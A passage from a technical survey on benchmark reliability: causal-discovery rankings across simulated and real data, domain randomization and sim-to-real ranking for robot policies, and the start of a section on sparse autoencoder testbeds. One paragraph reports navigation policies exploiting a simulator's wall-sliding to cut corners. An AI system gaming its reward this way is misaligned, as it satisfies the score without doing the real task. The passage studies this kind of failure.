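| Arrow | Pretrained | 0.34 | 0.31 | 0.27 | 35.9 |
| DAS | Assumed form | 0.34 | 0.21 | 0.16 | 64.8 |
| AVICI | Pretrained | 0.32 | 0.28 | 0.33 | 31.8 |
| PC | Search | 0.31 | 0.33 | 0.22 | 31.1 |
| DAGMA | Gradient descent | 0.28 | 0.18 | 0.18 | 39.7 |
| NOTEARS | Gradient descent | 0.28 | 0.20 | 0.18 | 35.2 |
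| RandomRegress | Control | 0.28 | 0.25 | 0.20 | 108.3 |
| LiNGAM | Assumed form | 0.21 | 0.20 | 0.24 | 34.7 |

FoundCause has the highest F1 in all three families. It also has the lowest SHD on the synthetic and semantic SCMs, but on the formula SCMs TabCausal has the lowest and FoundCause is fifth. The SHD ranking on the formula SCMs deserves little weight. These SCMs have 33 edges on average, so a method that always returned an empty graph would have an SHD of about 33 and an F1 of zero. Only TabCausal, CDIS, PC and AVICI have a lower SHD than that, and the F1 scores of CDIS and PC are barely above the control's.

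### How much of the order survives

Across all 18 methods, Kendall's tau on the F1 scores in the table is 0.64 between the synthetic and semantic families, 0.48 between synthetic and formula, and 0.69 between semantic and formula. All three are much higher than the −0.40 between Rogers and GeneNetWeaver.

Much of the agreement comes from FoundCause, TabCausal, GIES and CDFM, which hold the first four places in every family. Without them, tau between the synthetic and formula families falls to 0.12. For the remaining 14 methods, then, the order on synthetic SCMs says almost nothing about the order on formula SCMs. (The other two values fall to 0.43 and 0.50.)

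TabCausal and GIES, both in the top four, also flip rank by the definition used here. TabCausal leads by 0.02 (about three standard errors) on the synthetic SCMs and trails by 0.13 (about seven) on the semantic ones.

CauScale's F1 falls from 0.41 on the synthetic SCMs to 0.25 on the semantic ones, where it only equals the control, and its rank falls from fifth to twelfth (tied with another method both times). CauScale does better on large graphs, and the semantic graphs are small, but size explains little of this drop, because CauScale still scores 0.39 on synthetic SCMs with 20 variables. Size explains about half of its reversal with AVICI. CauScale leads AVICI by 0.09 over all synthetic SCMs and trails it by 0.12 on the formula SCMs, but it already trails by 0.01 on synthetic SCMs with 20 variables.

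RandomRegress, a control that orders the variables at random, has a higher F1 on the semantic SCMs than DAS, LiNGAM, DAGMA, NOTEARS and NOTEARS-MLP. Ranking these five on that family would therefore compare methods that all failed to beat the control.

### Graph shape

To find out why rankings change, Li and colleagues calculated interaction scores for each design factor of the synthetic family. The largest effects of graph shape appear on "bipartite layered" graphs, where variables are arranged in stages and edges run from one stage to another. On these graphs, CDIS gains 0.192 and GIES 0.120, while DAGMA loses 0.108 and AVICI 0.089.

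The explanation is that independence tests can identify the direction of some arrows but not others. If A and C both cause B, then A and C are unrelated overall but become related among cases with the same value of B. This arrangement, called a collider, reveals the direction of both arrows. A chain from A through B to C implies the same independences as the reverse chain, so the tests cannot tell which way its arrows point. Layered graphs have many colliders, which CDIS and GIES can use. Trees have few, because most of their variables have a single parent.

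Scoring adds to the effect. PC and GIES leave an edge undirected when the data do not determine its direction. Li and colleagues then assign a direction at random, so some correctly located edges count as errors.

These differences are large enough to reverse rankings. CDIS beats AVICI on bipartite layered graphs (0.58 vs. 0.24) but loses to it on trees (0.31 vs. 0.40). GIES beats TabCausal on the layered graphs (0.61 vs. 0.47) but loses to it on trees (0.44 vs. 0.55). FoundCause leads on all ten graph families.

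### Number of variables

When the number of variables increases from 10 to 100, CauScale's F1 rises from 0.35 to 0.48 and its rank goes from fourteenth to second. It is the only method that improves. AVICI's F1 falls from 0.41 to 0.16 and its rank goes from tenth to seventeenth, below the control.

CauScale is designed for large graphs and was trained on simulated graphs of up to hundreds of variables. Li and colleagues suggest that AVICI, Arrow and CDFM decline because they judge very many variable pairs, so uncertainty accumulates, and because their training data centred on different kinds of problem.

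Tau between the method rankings at 10 and 100 variables is 0.36, lower than between any two of the three families. A benchmark with only 10 variables would therefore mislead someone with 100 variables more than a benchmark of synthetic SCMs would mislead someone with formula-like data. FoundCause ranks first at every size, although its score falls from 0.67 to 0.56.

### Rules and noise

LiNGAM assumes that every variable is a weighted sum of its parents plus noise that does not follow a normal distribution. Under that assumption, the remainder from a regression is independent of the predictor only when the effect is regressed on its cause, so LiNGAM can infer the direction. As expected, LiNGAM has the largest gain on linear rules, at 0.069. NOTEARS also assumes linear rules but loses 0.023 on them. Li and colleagues explain that it minimizes squared error, which ignores the information about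 direction in non-normal noise.

On tree-based rules, where a variable jumps from one value to another when a parent crosses a threshold, AVICI gains 0.100 and GIES loses 0.091. Such jumps are hard to express as linear effects, but AVICI can represent nonlinear effects, and its training data may have included similar patterns.

AVICI gains only relative to other methods. Its F1 is 0.21 on tree-based rules and 0.20 on linear ones, while nearly every other method gets worse, and GIES still beats it on tree-based rules, 0.27 to 0.21. LiNGAM's F1 on linear rules is only 0.13, against 0.08 for the control. One reason is that each synthetic SCM mixes several kinds of rules, from at least two in the smallest graphs to as many as ten in the largest. LiNGAM assumes that all the rules are linear, and almost no SCM in the synthetic family meets that assumption, so its low rank there isn't evidence of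 how it performs on data that do.

Changing the rules does reverse rankings elsewhere. GIES beats TabCausal by 0.59 to 0.43 on linear rules but loses by 0.27 to 0.34 on tree-based ones. FoundCause leads on all 16 kinds of rule.

Noise types separate the methods less than rules do, with two exceptions. Noise with occasional large outliers gives LiNGAM a gain of 0.126, because outliers make the noise less normal. But when the simulator corrupts about 2.5% of the recorded values with large jumps, LiNGAM's F1 drops from 0.26 on clean data to 0.06. The two cases probably differ because an outlier in a variable's noise passes to that variable's effects, while a recording error changes only one entry and carries no information about causes.

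The second exception is noise whose spread depends on a variable's parents. NOTEARS-MLP gains 0.097 on it, but the control also gains 0.059. The control does no causal reasoning, so part of any gain on this noise may be an artifact of scale.

### Correlated starting variables

Most methods assume that root variables, those without parents, are independent of each other. In 200 of the synthetic SCMs, the roots depend on each other. When a shared hidden factor links them, CDIS scores 0.27 and DAGMA 0.32. When the roots instead form a random point inside a ball, CDIS scores 0.45 and DAGMA 0.24.

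Li and colleagues suggest that search methods infer false edges from the correlation between roots, while methods based on gradient descent are less harmed by it. This design factor matters because real datasets rarely include every common cause.

### Sample size and interventions

Sample count strongly affected the ranking of gene-network methods but had less effect here, at least at the top. Li and colleagues took 100 synthetic SCMs of 30 variables and varied the number of rows from 100 to 10,000. FoundCause led throughout, and its score rose from 0.43 to 0.64 at 1,000 rows and 0.66 at 10,000. Most methods stopped improving by about 2,000 rows. Two pretrained methods peaked and then got worse with more data. By 10,000 rows, CauScale had fallen from 0.41 to 0.35 and Arrow from 0.36 to 0.33.

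On 100 SCMs of the same size, TabCausal came first under all six intervention designs, with scores between 0.517 and 0.542. IGSP was fourth of seven on the default design, at 0.400, but last, at 0.127, when each intervention changed two to four variables at once.

IGSP tests whether relationships stay the same under an intervention, and Li and colleagues suggest that it had too few rows per intervention to do so reliably. This is consistent with the row counts in this design. There are 50 ways to choose two, three or four of the six possible targets, so 200 rows leave about four per combination, compared with about 33 per target in the default design. The explanation fits less well when 800 of the 1,000 rows are interventions on single variables, where IGSP also fell, to 0.312. Each target then has more rows than in the default design, but the number of rows without interventions drops from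 800 to 200.

### How coefficients are drawn

NOTEARS is the clearest case of a leading method that fell in the rankings when the generator changed. Simulations of linear SCMs usually draw each coefficient with a magnitude between 0.5 and 2 and a random sign, and give every variable noise of variance 1. Variance then tends to increase from causes to effects, and some methods exploit this artifact, called varsortability.

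Herman, Wahl and colleagues (2025) argue in *Unitless Unrestricted Markov-Consistent SCM Generation* that this pattern is not physical, because a variable's variance depends on the units a scientist chooses. They propose a generator that gives every variable a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. For a variable with one parent, it draws a number r between 0 and 1, sets the coefficient to r or −r, and gives the noise a standard deviation of √(1 − r²), so the variable's variance is r² + (1 − r²) = 1.

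When a variable has several parents, the generator draws random coefficients whose squares add up to r². Correlations between the parents can push the variable's variance away from 1, so the generator divides the coefficients and the noise by the resulting standard deviation. On average, noise accounts for a smaller share of the variance in variables with more parents. Unlike some earlier remedies, the generator doesn't limit how strong a parent's effect can be relative to the noise.

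Herman and colleagues then ran PC, NOTEARS and several other algorithms on data from the usual recipe, from their own generator and from four earlier proposals for removing the artifact. NOTEARS, which its inventors introduced with data from the usual recipe, had the best F1 on that recipe, closely followed by a search method called BOSS. NOTEARS's score fell more than any other method's on every alternative, and BOSS took the lead. That lead was smaller on the new generator than on the four earlier remedies, so the size of a lead depends on how the generator draws its coefficients even after the artifact is gone. The researchers changed only how the simulator chose its coefficients and noise, and did not rescale any finished dataset.

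### A different simulator for each new method

The inventors of a method often choose the simulator for its first test. *Interpretable, multi-dimensional Evaluation Framework for Causal Discovery from observational i.i.d. Data* (Velev and Lessmann, 2024) compares the original papers of 14 algorithms and finds that they used different sample sizes, edge densities and rival methods. Only about a third compared the new method with LiNGAM or with a hybrid of search and independence tests. None simulated data from nonlinear rules for which there is no theoretical guarantee that the data determine the graph. The published scores therefore cannot be combined into one ranking.

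Velev and Lessmann ran all 14 algorithms on 15,360 datasets each, varying seven design factors: sample size, number of variables, graph type, edge density, share of nonlinear rules, coefficient size, and whether they standardized the data. They ranked the algorithms by how close their results came to a perfect one, using a single score that combined six measures, including F1 and SHD. Standardization interacted with more of the other factors than any other factor did. DAGMA, NOTEARS-MLP and the related method GOLEM produced two clusters of scores, a high one mostly from data on the original scale and a low one from standardized data.

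Velev and Lessmann used only standardized data for their final ranking. The winner was R²-SortnRegress, which regresses each variable on all the others and orders the variables by how well the regressions predict them. Velev and Lessmann recommend it for real data. However, Herman and colleagues point out that the usual way of simulating data also makes this predictability rise from causes to effects, and standardizing the finished data does not remove the pattern. In data from their own generator, the pattern is mildly reversed. R²-SortnRegress may therefore have benefited from a second artifact of the simulator after standardizing had removed the first. Herman and colleagues did not test the method, so how far its rank would fall on their data is unknown.

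*CausalProfiler* (Panayiotou, Poinsot and colleagues, 2025) makes such choices explicit by asking the user to define a "space of interest", which specifies the number of variables, the density of edges, the share of hidden variables, the type of rule (linear, neural or tabular) and the noise distribution. The program then draws SCMs at random from that space. According to the paper, a method's errors show how well it performs with limited data if its assumptions hold throughout the space, and how robust it is to violations of those assumptions if they fail.

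This would give LiNGAM a fairer comparison with PC than the synthetic family's mixed SCMs do. A user could define one space with linear rules and non-normal noise, which satisfies LiNGAM's assumptions, and another with neural rules, which violates them. Li and colleagues' results suggest that which method ranks higher depends on the data. PC leads LiNGAM by 0.10 on the synthetic SCMs but trails it on the formula SCMs by 0.02, or about one standard error.

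Panayiotou and colleagues prove that the program can produce any dataset in the chosen space if its tabular rules are expressive enough, but they note that some SCMs may still be much less likely than others. A method's average rank over the space therefore depends on those probabilities, just as CLR's average rank depended on the mix of gene-network sources.

### Pretrained methods and their training simulators

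Unlike classical methods, which start from scratch on each table, pretrained methods have already learned from simulated SCMs. If those resemble the SCMs in the test, a high score may reflect familiarity as well as skill. This problem grows over time because developers can train new models on any public benchmark. Li and colleagues therefore released only half of their SCMs and kept the rest for testing.

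They also tried to measure the overlap. For each pretrained method, they used its paper or code to list which of their graph families, rules, noise types and root distributions its training had covered. FoundCause had the broadest coverage, averaging 49% across the four lists and including 13 of the 16 kinds of rule, followed by TabCausal with 45%. CauScale and SEA had the narrowest, at 13%. The researchers then expressed each method's score relative to the average of four search methods:

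R = (method's F1 − average F1 of CDIS, GIES, IGSP and PC) / that average

Familiarity does not appear to explain the methods' success, because R was at most 6 points lower on categories outside their training than on covered ones. AVICI had this largest drop. TabCausal's R was 4 points lower on uncovered categories, at 22%, and FoundCause's was about 60% on both. Li and colleagues conclude that overlap between training and test categories affects how to interpret the scores more than it affects the order of the methods.

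This test is weaker than it looks, particularly for rules. An SCM with 30 variables mixes four to six kinds of rule and counts toward the average for each of them. FoundCause's training left only three kinds uncovered, so an SCM that counts as uncovered still consists mostly of rules like those FoundCause was trained on. A stronger test would use SCMs built entirely from uncovered rules.

Two other factors may also have affected the ranking. All four researchers developed TabCausal, which finished second on the synthetic SCMs and had the lowest SHD on the formula ones. They also replaced FoundCause's own rule for deciding which edges to report with a fixed cutoff of 0.5, because the cutoff gave it better average scores on the benchmark. They disclosed this change, but choosing a method's setting by its benchmark score favours that method.

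### Real tables

Li and colleagues also ran the methods on 13 real datasets with published graphs. Six are general tables on subjects such as abalone, car fuel consumption and ozone. The others are measurements of signalling proteins in cells, four datasets on traffic in an online shop's software, and two from Causal Chambers, physical devices built for testing causal methods. Using only observational data, CDFM had the highest F1, at 0.39, followed by TabCausal at 0.34. FoundCause, which had ranked first on all three simulated families, scored 0.21, so its lead did not carry over to the real datasets. On the seven datasets with interventions, TabCausal led with 0.46.

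Experts specified the published graphs or inferred them from experiments, but the graphs are not verified and others might be correct. Causal Chambers are probably the most reliable source, since the experimenters control the causal relationships in them. Each method's score also varied widely across datasets, so a few datasets strongly influence the averages, and the gap between CDFM and TabCausal may mean little. PC and CDIS could not finish four of the largest datasets within the time limit, so the researchers ran both methods with reduced settings on those four.

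Errors in the published graphs would tend to lower every method's score. CDFM scored nearly as well on the real tables as on the synthetic SCMs (0.39 against 0.42), while FoundCause lost two-thirds of its score. Errors in the graphs are therefore unlikely to explain all of FoundCause's drop, unless they happen to resemble CDFM's own mistakes.

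## Does randomizing the simulator protect robot policies from overfitting to it?

FoundCause led on simulated SCMs but not on real tables. The same problem is worse in robotics, because roboticists use simulators to train their methods as well as to score them. Each method is a policy, usually a neural network that takes in sensor readings and returns motor commands. In reinforcement learning, a program runs the policy through many short trials, called episodes, and adjusts the network to increase the return, which is the total reward the policy earns in an episode.

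Domain randomization means training on many randomly altered versions of the simulator. It often closes most of the gap between simulated and real performance if the real robot lies within the range of the alterations. Whether a simulator ranks policies in the same order as a real robot is a separate question, which researchers test with different experiments.

### How a policy exploits a simulator's errors

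Training rewards any behavior that raises the return, even if it is impossible outside the simulator. *Sim2Real Predictivity* (Kadian, Truong and colleagues, 2019) describes an example from the simulator Habitat, where policies navigate through scanned buildings to a given point. When a simulated robot hits a wall, it slides along the wall instead of stopping. Many simulators work this way because it makes control smoother for human players. The trained policies used the sliding to cut corners, sometimes taking paths that appeared to run through the wall. These policies failed on the real robot because its bumper stops the motors on contact.

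A simulator can also mislead without any such obvious flaw. In *Assessing Transferability from Simulation to Reality for Reinforcement Learning*, Muratore, Gienger and Peters (2019) trained policies for a plate that tilts to keep a ball at its center and a cart that moves to balance a pole. Policies trained on a single simulator, set to the manufacturer's values, solved both tasks in simulation. On the real machines, they failed in all but two of the trials with the ball and in every trial with the pole.

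### Domain randomization step by step

*Domain Randomization and Generative Models for Robotic Grasping* (2017) traces the idea of randomizing simulators to a 1997 proposal by Jakobi, who wanted to completely randomize every aspect of a simulator that has no basis in reality and slightly randomize every aspect that does.

Peng, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2017), in *Sim-to-Real Transfer of Robotic Control with Dynamics Randomization*, trained a robot arm to push a puck to a target. Their procedure had four steps:

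1. Choose the parameters to vary. They chose 95, including the mass of each link of the arm, the friction of the puck, the height of the table, the delay between commands and the noise in the sensors.
2. Choose a range for each. Link masses ran from a quarter of the default to four times the default, puck friction from 0.1 to 5, and table height from 0.73 to 0.77 meters.
3. At the start of each episode, draw a value for every parameter and keep it until the episode ends. (The delay and the sensor noise also varied from step to step.)
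4. Adjust the policy to raise its average return over the draws.

If θ stands for the policy's own settings, ξ for one draw of the simulator's parameters, and J(θ, ξ) for the policy's expected return in that simulator, the objective is to find the θ that maximizes

J(θ) = E_ξ[J(θ, ξ)]

where E_ξ is the average over all possible draws. Each ξ is a simulator variant. A trick that works only at one exact friction value pays off in few of the draws, so it adds little to the average. But a trick that works in every variant is as profitable as before. Randomizing friction and mass in Habitat would not have stopped policies from sliding along walls.

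### Simulation optimization bias

Training can only average over a finite number of simulators. With n draws it maximizes

Ĵ_n(θ) = (1/n) × the sum of J(θ, ξ_i) over the n draws

The policy that does best on those n draws owes part of its score to the luck of the draw. Muratore and colleagues call the resulting overestimate the simulation optimization bias:

bias = E[max over θ of Ĵ_n(θ)] − max over θ of J(θ)

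This difference is never negative. Let θ* be the policy that is best over all possible draws. On any set of draws, the best policy for that set scores at least as high as θ*. Averaged over many sets, θ* scores J(θ*), which is the second term, so the first term cannot be smaller.

Muratore and colleagues give the example of a person in a catapult who is on either Mars or Venus, doesn't know which, and wants to fly as low as possible by choosing how far to stretch the spring. Each planet has a different setting that gives a height of zero. If training samples only one planet, it finds that planet's setting and predicts a height of zero. No setting gives zero on both planets, so even the best compromise has an average height above zero, and the prediction is too low by that amount. Drawing more samples reduces the error.

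Nobody can compute the bias directly, because that would require knowing θ*. Muratore and colleagues instead estimate the optimality gap, which is how much return a candidate policy θ_c loses compared with the best one:

G(θ_c) = J(θ*) − J(θ_c)

The estimate from n draws is

Ĝ_n(θ_c) = max over θ of Ĵ_n(θ) − Ĵ_n(θ_c)

On average, this estimate exceeds the true gap by exactly the simulation optimization bias, so it is conservative. The estimate also shrinks on average as n grows. In the catapult example with 30 sampled planets, the estimated gap for a deliberately imperfect candidate was about 4.97 meters, while the true gap was about 4.23 meters.

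Their algorithm, SPOTA, uses the estimate to decide when to stop training. It trains a candidate policy on one set of sampled simulators, then several reference policies, each on a fresh set. It runs the candidate and each reference on that reference's simulators, with the same starting states and sensor noise for both, and records how far the candidate falls behind. It resamples these differences to compute an upper confidence bound on the gap. If the bound is above a threshold chosen by the researcher, SPOTA repeats the process with more simulators. This takes a lot of simulation. With ten references and sets of equal size, only one eleventh of the simulated data would train the policy that ends up on the robot.

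Policies trained by SPOTA transferred successfully to the real machines in most trials. However, the bound covers only simulators drawn from the same ranges. Muratore and colleagues say their method assumes the target lies within those ranges, which nobody can guarantee for a physical machine. All their policies had more trouble with the real pole than with the real ball. The researchers attribute this to effects missing from the simulator, such as wear on a plastic gear, which could not be randomized because the simulator had no parameters for them.

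### The first experiments

*Domain Randomization for Transferring Deep Neural Networks* (Tobin, Fong and colleagues, 2017) randomized appearance rather than physics. The researchers trained a network to find the position of an object on a table from one camera image, using only crude simulated images. Each image had random lighting, a slightly different camera position, up to ten distracting objects, and random colors, gradients or checker patterns on every surface. The patterns were not meant to look realistic, but the researchers hoped that with enough variety, a real photograph would be just one more variation to the network.

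On 480 real photographs of eight geometric shapes, the networks located the object with an average error of about 1.5 cm, and a robot using two of them picked up the right object in 38 of 40 attempts. The error in simulation was 0.3 to 0.5 cm, so randomization had narrowed the gap but not closed it. Accuracy fell sharply when training used fewer than 1,000 textures. Accuracy also depended on which features were randomized. Leaving distracting objects out of training raised the error on cluttered photographs from 1.8 to 7.2 cm, while leaving out image noise made almost no difference.

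In the puck experiment, Peng and colleagues compared four policies by scoring each in simulators with randomly drawn parameters and then on the real arm.

| Policy | Success in simulation | Success on the robot | Robot trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Randomized, with memory | 0.91 | 0.89 | 28 |
| Randomized, sees the last eight states and actions | 0.87 | 0.70 | 20 |
| Randomized, sees only the present | 0.83 | 0.67 | 12 |
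| Not randomized, sees only the present | 0.51 | 0.00 | 10 |

The last two rows are the fairest test of randomization, because their networks are the same. The four policies rank in the same order in both columns, although 12 and 20 trials are too few to distinguish 0.67 from 0.70.

The researchers then retrained the policy that had memory, holding one kind of parameter fixed each time. Its success rate on the robot dropped from 0.89 to 0.64 with fixed link masses, 0.48 with fixed puck friction, 0.29 with a fixed delay between commands, and 0.25 without sensor noise. Randomizing delay and sensor noise mattered more than randomizing mass and friction, which are the obvious things to vary in a pushing task. With all parameters randomized, the policy still had a success rate of 0.91 when the researchers taped a packet of chips to the bottom of the puck.

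### Ranges that widen automatically

Choosing 95 ranges by hand is laborious, and a choice that suits one robot may not suit the next. *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand* (Akkaya, Andrychowicz and colleagues, 2019), from the AI company OpenAI, automated the choice. Training starts from a single simulator variant calibrated to the physical hand, so every range has zero width. In some episodes, the program sets one randomly chosen parameter to the upper or lower end of its current range, draws the others at random from their ranges, and records how well the policy does. Once it has enough results for that end, it averages them. It moves the end outward by a fixed step if the average is above a high threshold, and back if the average is below a low one.

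The first test used a simpler task, turning a block to a series of target positions. The scores are the average number of successes in a row, capped at 50, in 500 simulated trials and 10 trials on the real hand.

| Policy | Simulation | Robot |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier policy from 2018, run again | 33.8 | 4.0 |
| Hand-set ranges | 42.5 | 2.7 |
| Automatic ranges, small | 21.0 | 1.4 |
| Automatic ranges, medium | 34.4 | 3.2 |
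| Automatic ranges, large | 40.5 | 13.3 |
| Automatic ranges, XL | 45.0 | 16.0 |
| Automatic ranges, XXL | 46.7 | 32.0 |

Policies with wider ranges consistently did better on the robot. The XXL ranges were on (geometric) average about twice as wide as those the policy with hand-set ranges could handle. XL and XXL also had more training and computing power, which may explain part of their advantage. The "large" policy can be compared more fairly with the hand-set one, because both trained for almost 14 days with the same computing power.

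That pair's ranking also flips. The policy with hand-set ranges leads by 2.0 in simulation (about two standard errors) and trails by 10.6 on the robot (about three). The simulated test drew its variants from ranges very similar to the hand-set ones, so that policy was scored on conditions much like those it had trained in. Over all seven policies, Kendall's tau between simulation and robot is 0.62, and the same policy ranked first on both.

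The 2018 policy originally averaged 18.8 on the robot. Akkaya and colleagues think the average fell to 4.0 because they had since modified the hand and the simulator. They had tuned the old ranges to the old hardware.

The Rubik's cube results were measured in rotations and flips of the cube, with 43 needed for a full solution. Training with hand-set randomization ranges gave an average of 1.8. The best policy trained with automatic ranges averaged 26.8 and fully solved the cube in 2 of 10 trials. That policy had trained for months, and the project used about 13,000 years of simulated experience in total.

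### The cost of wide ranges

The usual objection to domain randomization is that wide ranges make a policy cautious. In the catapult example, suppose both planets are equally likely and their springs are equally stiff. The best single setting is then about 70% of the way from the Venus optimum to the Mars optimum, because gravity is weaker on Mars and a wrong setting there sends the person higher. This compromise is optimal on neither planet, and it does worse on each as the difference in gravity grows.

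Muratore and colleagues saw this tradeoff in EPOpt, one of the methods they compared, which trains on randomized simulators but concentrates on the worst cases. EPOpt performed somewhat worse at the manufacturer's values but better under difficult conditions such as low friction. In the Rubik's cube project, the camera network trained without randomization estimated the cube's orientation with an error of 4.0° in simulation, compared with 6.5° for the network trained with it. On real images, the errors were 128.8° and 7.8°, so the accuracy lost in simulation was small compared with the accuracy gained on real images.

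Wider ranges also slowed training when Akkaya and colleagues trained policies from scratch on fixed ranges. They suspect that beyond some width, training would fail because the policy would almost never earn a reward. Policies reached a high score much faster when the ranges widened automatically, since they faced each new variant only after mastering easier ones.

Another response is to give the policy memory. A policy that can work out which variant it is in doesn't have to compromise on one setting for all of them. In simulation, the Rubik's cube policy took about 5.6 seconds for its first flip of the cube and about 4 seconds for later ones, and erasing its memory partway through slowed it down again. A small network given only the memory could predict whether the simulated cube was larger or smaller than average more than 80% of the time, although nobody had trained the policy to store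 this information.

A third approach is to fit the ranges to real data. Muratore and colleagues describe a method by Chebotar and colleagues that runs the policy on the robot during training and shifts the distribution of simulator parameters so that the simulation better matches the robot's behavior. This reduces manual tuning, but someone still has to choose the starting distribution, and real robot data cost far more than simulated data.

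Sometimes randomization isn't necessary. *Perspectives on Sim2Real Transfer for Robotics* (2020), a workshop summary, reports that Dao and colleagues trained controllers for a two-legged robot in a good simulator without randomization, and they worked on the real robot.

### Does the simulator rank policies as the robot does?

None of this shows whether a simulator puts policies in the right order. To measure that, Kadian and colleagues built a room with cardboard obstacles, scanned it into Habitat, and ran nine navigation policies in both. Each policy made 45 trips in the real room, for a total of 40.5 hours. They then computed the Sim2Real Correlation Coefficient, which is the ordinary Pearson correlation between the policies' scores in simulation (s) and in reality (r):

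SRCC = covariance of s and r / (standard deviation of s × standard deviation of r)

A correlation coefficient near 1 means that improvements in simulation go with proportional improvements on the robot. With Habitat's settings from a 2019 public competition, the coefficient was only 0.18 for success rate, because nearly every policy succeeded almost every time in simulation. It was 0.60 for a score that also rewards short paths. On that score, 9 of the 36 pairs of policies were ordered differently in simulation than on the robot, which gives a Kendall's tau of 0.50.

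The researchers then tried every combination of sliding on or off and eleven levels of noise in the robot's movements. The best setting, with no sliding and no noise, raised the coefficients to 0.844 for success and 0.875 for the path score. It also reduced the number of pairs in the wrong order to 5, for a tau of 0.72. The best policy in the real room was already first under the competition setting, and its lead grew from 0.01 to 0.06 under the new one.

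These gains are probably somewhat inflated. Kadian and colleagues chose the one of 22 settings with the highest correlation across nine policies in one room, and then reported that same correlation. Muratore and colleagues describe the same kind of optimistic bias in choosing policies rather than simulator settings. Turning off sliding is easy to justify without the correlation, since real robots don't slide, but the choice of zero noise is less well supported.

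Li, Hsu and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Real-World Robot Manipulation Policies in Simulation*, object to relying on Pearson correlation alone. It penalizes a simulator that gets the order right but whose scores do not rise in a straight line with the real ones, and when all the policies are about equally good, small errors in the real scores can change it a lot. Rank correlations such as tau don't need a straight line, but they ignore how large each swap is. The researchers therefore propose the mean maximum rank violation (MMRV). For two policies i and j with real scores R_i and R_j,

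violation(i, j) = |R_i − R_j| if the simulator puts them in the wrong order, and 0 otherwise

MMRV = the average over all policies i of the largest violation(i, j)

An MMRV of zero means that the simulator ranked every pair correctly. On Kadian and colleagues' path scores, MMRV is about 0.11 under the competition setting and about 0.04 after tuning. The worst mistake under the competition setting, which tuning corrected, was a violation of 0.20 between two policies that scored 0.53 and 0.33 on the robot but 0.37 and 0.50 in simulation. Most of the remaining mistakes are between policies with similar real scores, and 45 trips are too few to settle their order.

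Li, Hsu and colleagues built SIMPLER, a set of simulated scenes for testing robot-arm policies trained on real demonstrations. They wanted the scenes to be realistic enough to rank policies correctly, not to copy reality exactly. They adjusted the simulated arm until it closely followed recorded movements, and they pasted photographs of the real background behind the simulated objects. Across about 1,500 episodes, they report a strong correlation between simulated and real performance.

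*AutoEval* (2025) found SIMPLER less dependable. SIMPLER's scores matched real results well on some tasks, such as opening a drawer, but the policy Open-π0 did very badly in simulation at putting an eggplant in a sink and often succeeded on the real robot. The paper attributes this to the remaining differences between SIMPLER and reality, which hurt some policies more than others. This is a large interaction between policy and simulator, which can reverse rankings. AutoEval avoids the problem by automating tests on the real robot, which cut the time people spent on evaluation by more than 99%. The paper also tested an easier substitute, the policy's prediction error on held-out data, and found that it was negatively correlated with real performance.

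How closely the simulator matches the particular experiment seems to matter most. *What do we learn from a large-scale study of pre-trained visual representations* (2023) compared methods for turning camera images into inputs for a policy, on four tasks that also had real demonstrations. Scores on CortexBench, a general simulated benchmark, had a correlation of −0.475 with real results, while scores in simulations that the researchers built to resemble their real setup had a correlation of 0.895. Anyone choosing a method by its CortexBench score would have tended to pick a worse one for these robots.

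### Training on varied simulators and scoring on them

Varied simulators therefore serve two purposes. Training on them makes a policy robust, and success is measured by how well that policy works on the robot. Evaluating on them tests whether a comparison between policies or methods depends on the simulator's settings. A set of variants that is good for one purpose can be bad for the other.

The nine navigation policies show this. For each of the three kinds of camera input, the policy trained with full movement noise did better on the robot than the one trained with half as much (0.74 against 0.59, 0.66 against 0.53, and 0.44 against 0.33). Yet the simulator ranked policies best with no noise at all. Kadian and colleagues suspect that their noise model was unlike the real robot's errors. An unrealistic disturbance can still teach a policy to correct its mistakes, but as part of a test it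 adds differences between scores that have nothing to do with the robot. (They trained only one policy per setting, so the first half of this comparison is weaker than the second.)

Ranges that work for training may be too wide for scoring. By the end of training, the Rubik's cube project was drawing gravity from between 6 and 14 meters per second squared. Such a wide range does little harm to a policy that can adapt. But if two methods swapped ranks at a gravity of 14, that wouldn't matter for robots used on Earth. Ranges for scoring should cover the conditions that users might plausibly meet, and the same goes for interpretability testbeds.

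The proof of simulation optimization bias still holds if θ stands for a method in a benchmark instead of a policy. The winner's average score on n variants therefore overestimates, on average, what the best method would achieve over all possible variants. This bias is largest when there are few variants. The remedy is to score the winner again on variants that weren't used to choose it.

Akkaya and colleagues used the procedure for widening parameter ranges only for training, but it could also help test rankings. It sets one parameter to the edge of its range while the others vary. A benchmarker could do the same to find how far each design factor can move before two methods change places, rather than before one policy's performance drops.

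Training on randomized simulators needs only a high average return over the variants, but a ranking test has to keep the scores for each variant separate. An average can hide reversals in the ranking, as CLR's mean rank did.

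## Do rankings of sparse autoencoders survive changes in width, sparsity and correlation?

The ranking of SAE types mostly held when Chanin and Garriga-Alonso changed the settings of their testbed, SynthSAEBench. It changed in one sweep, where each feature's strength varied widely between firings. It also changed when a second group trained three of the same types on the same testbed with its own training settings and score. So far, choices about the SAEs and the scoring have changed the ranking more than the testbed's width, sparsity or correlation have, although some sweeps of those three settings were narrow.

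### Six types of SAE

In most types of SAE, the encoder computes a list f of unit activities from an activation a, and the decoder computes the reconstruction â from f:

f = σ(W_enc(a − b_dec) + b_enc)

â = W_dec f + b_dec

W_enc and W_dec are matrices, and b_enc and b_dec are offsets. Training adjusts all four to reduce the squared error between a and â. Each column of W_dec is the direction of one unit, and the function σ sets weak units to zero. The types of sparse autoencoder differ mainly in how they limit L0, the average number of active units.

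- An L1 SAE adds a penalty on the sum of the unit activities. The penalty switches most units off, but it also shrinks the activities that remain.
- A TopK SAE keeps the k most active units on each input and sets the rest to zero.
- A BatchTopK SAE keeps the most active units across a whole batch of inputs, k per input on average, so one input can use more units than another.
- A JumpReLU SAE learns a threshold for each unit. Activity above the threshold passes through unchanged, and activity below it becomes zero.
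- A Matryoshka SAE trains nested groups of units, such as the first 128, the first 512 and so on, and each group has to rebuild the input alone. According to *Learning Multilevel Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, this prevents specialized units from absorbing the roles of general ones.
- A Matching Pursuit SAE has no encoder. It picks the unit whose direction best fits the activation, subtracts that unit's contribution, and repeats on the remainder until it has made k picks.

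Chanin and Garriga-Alonso tested all of these except TopK. Their Matryoshka SAE uses the BatchTopK rule inside each group.

### How SynthSAEBench makes an activation

The generator starts from a fixed set of feature directions. It draws each one at random, scales it to length 1, and then nudges the whole set for 100 steps to reduce the overlaps. To produce one activation, it goes through four steps:

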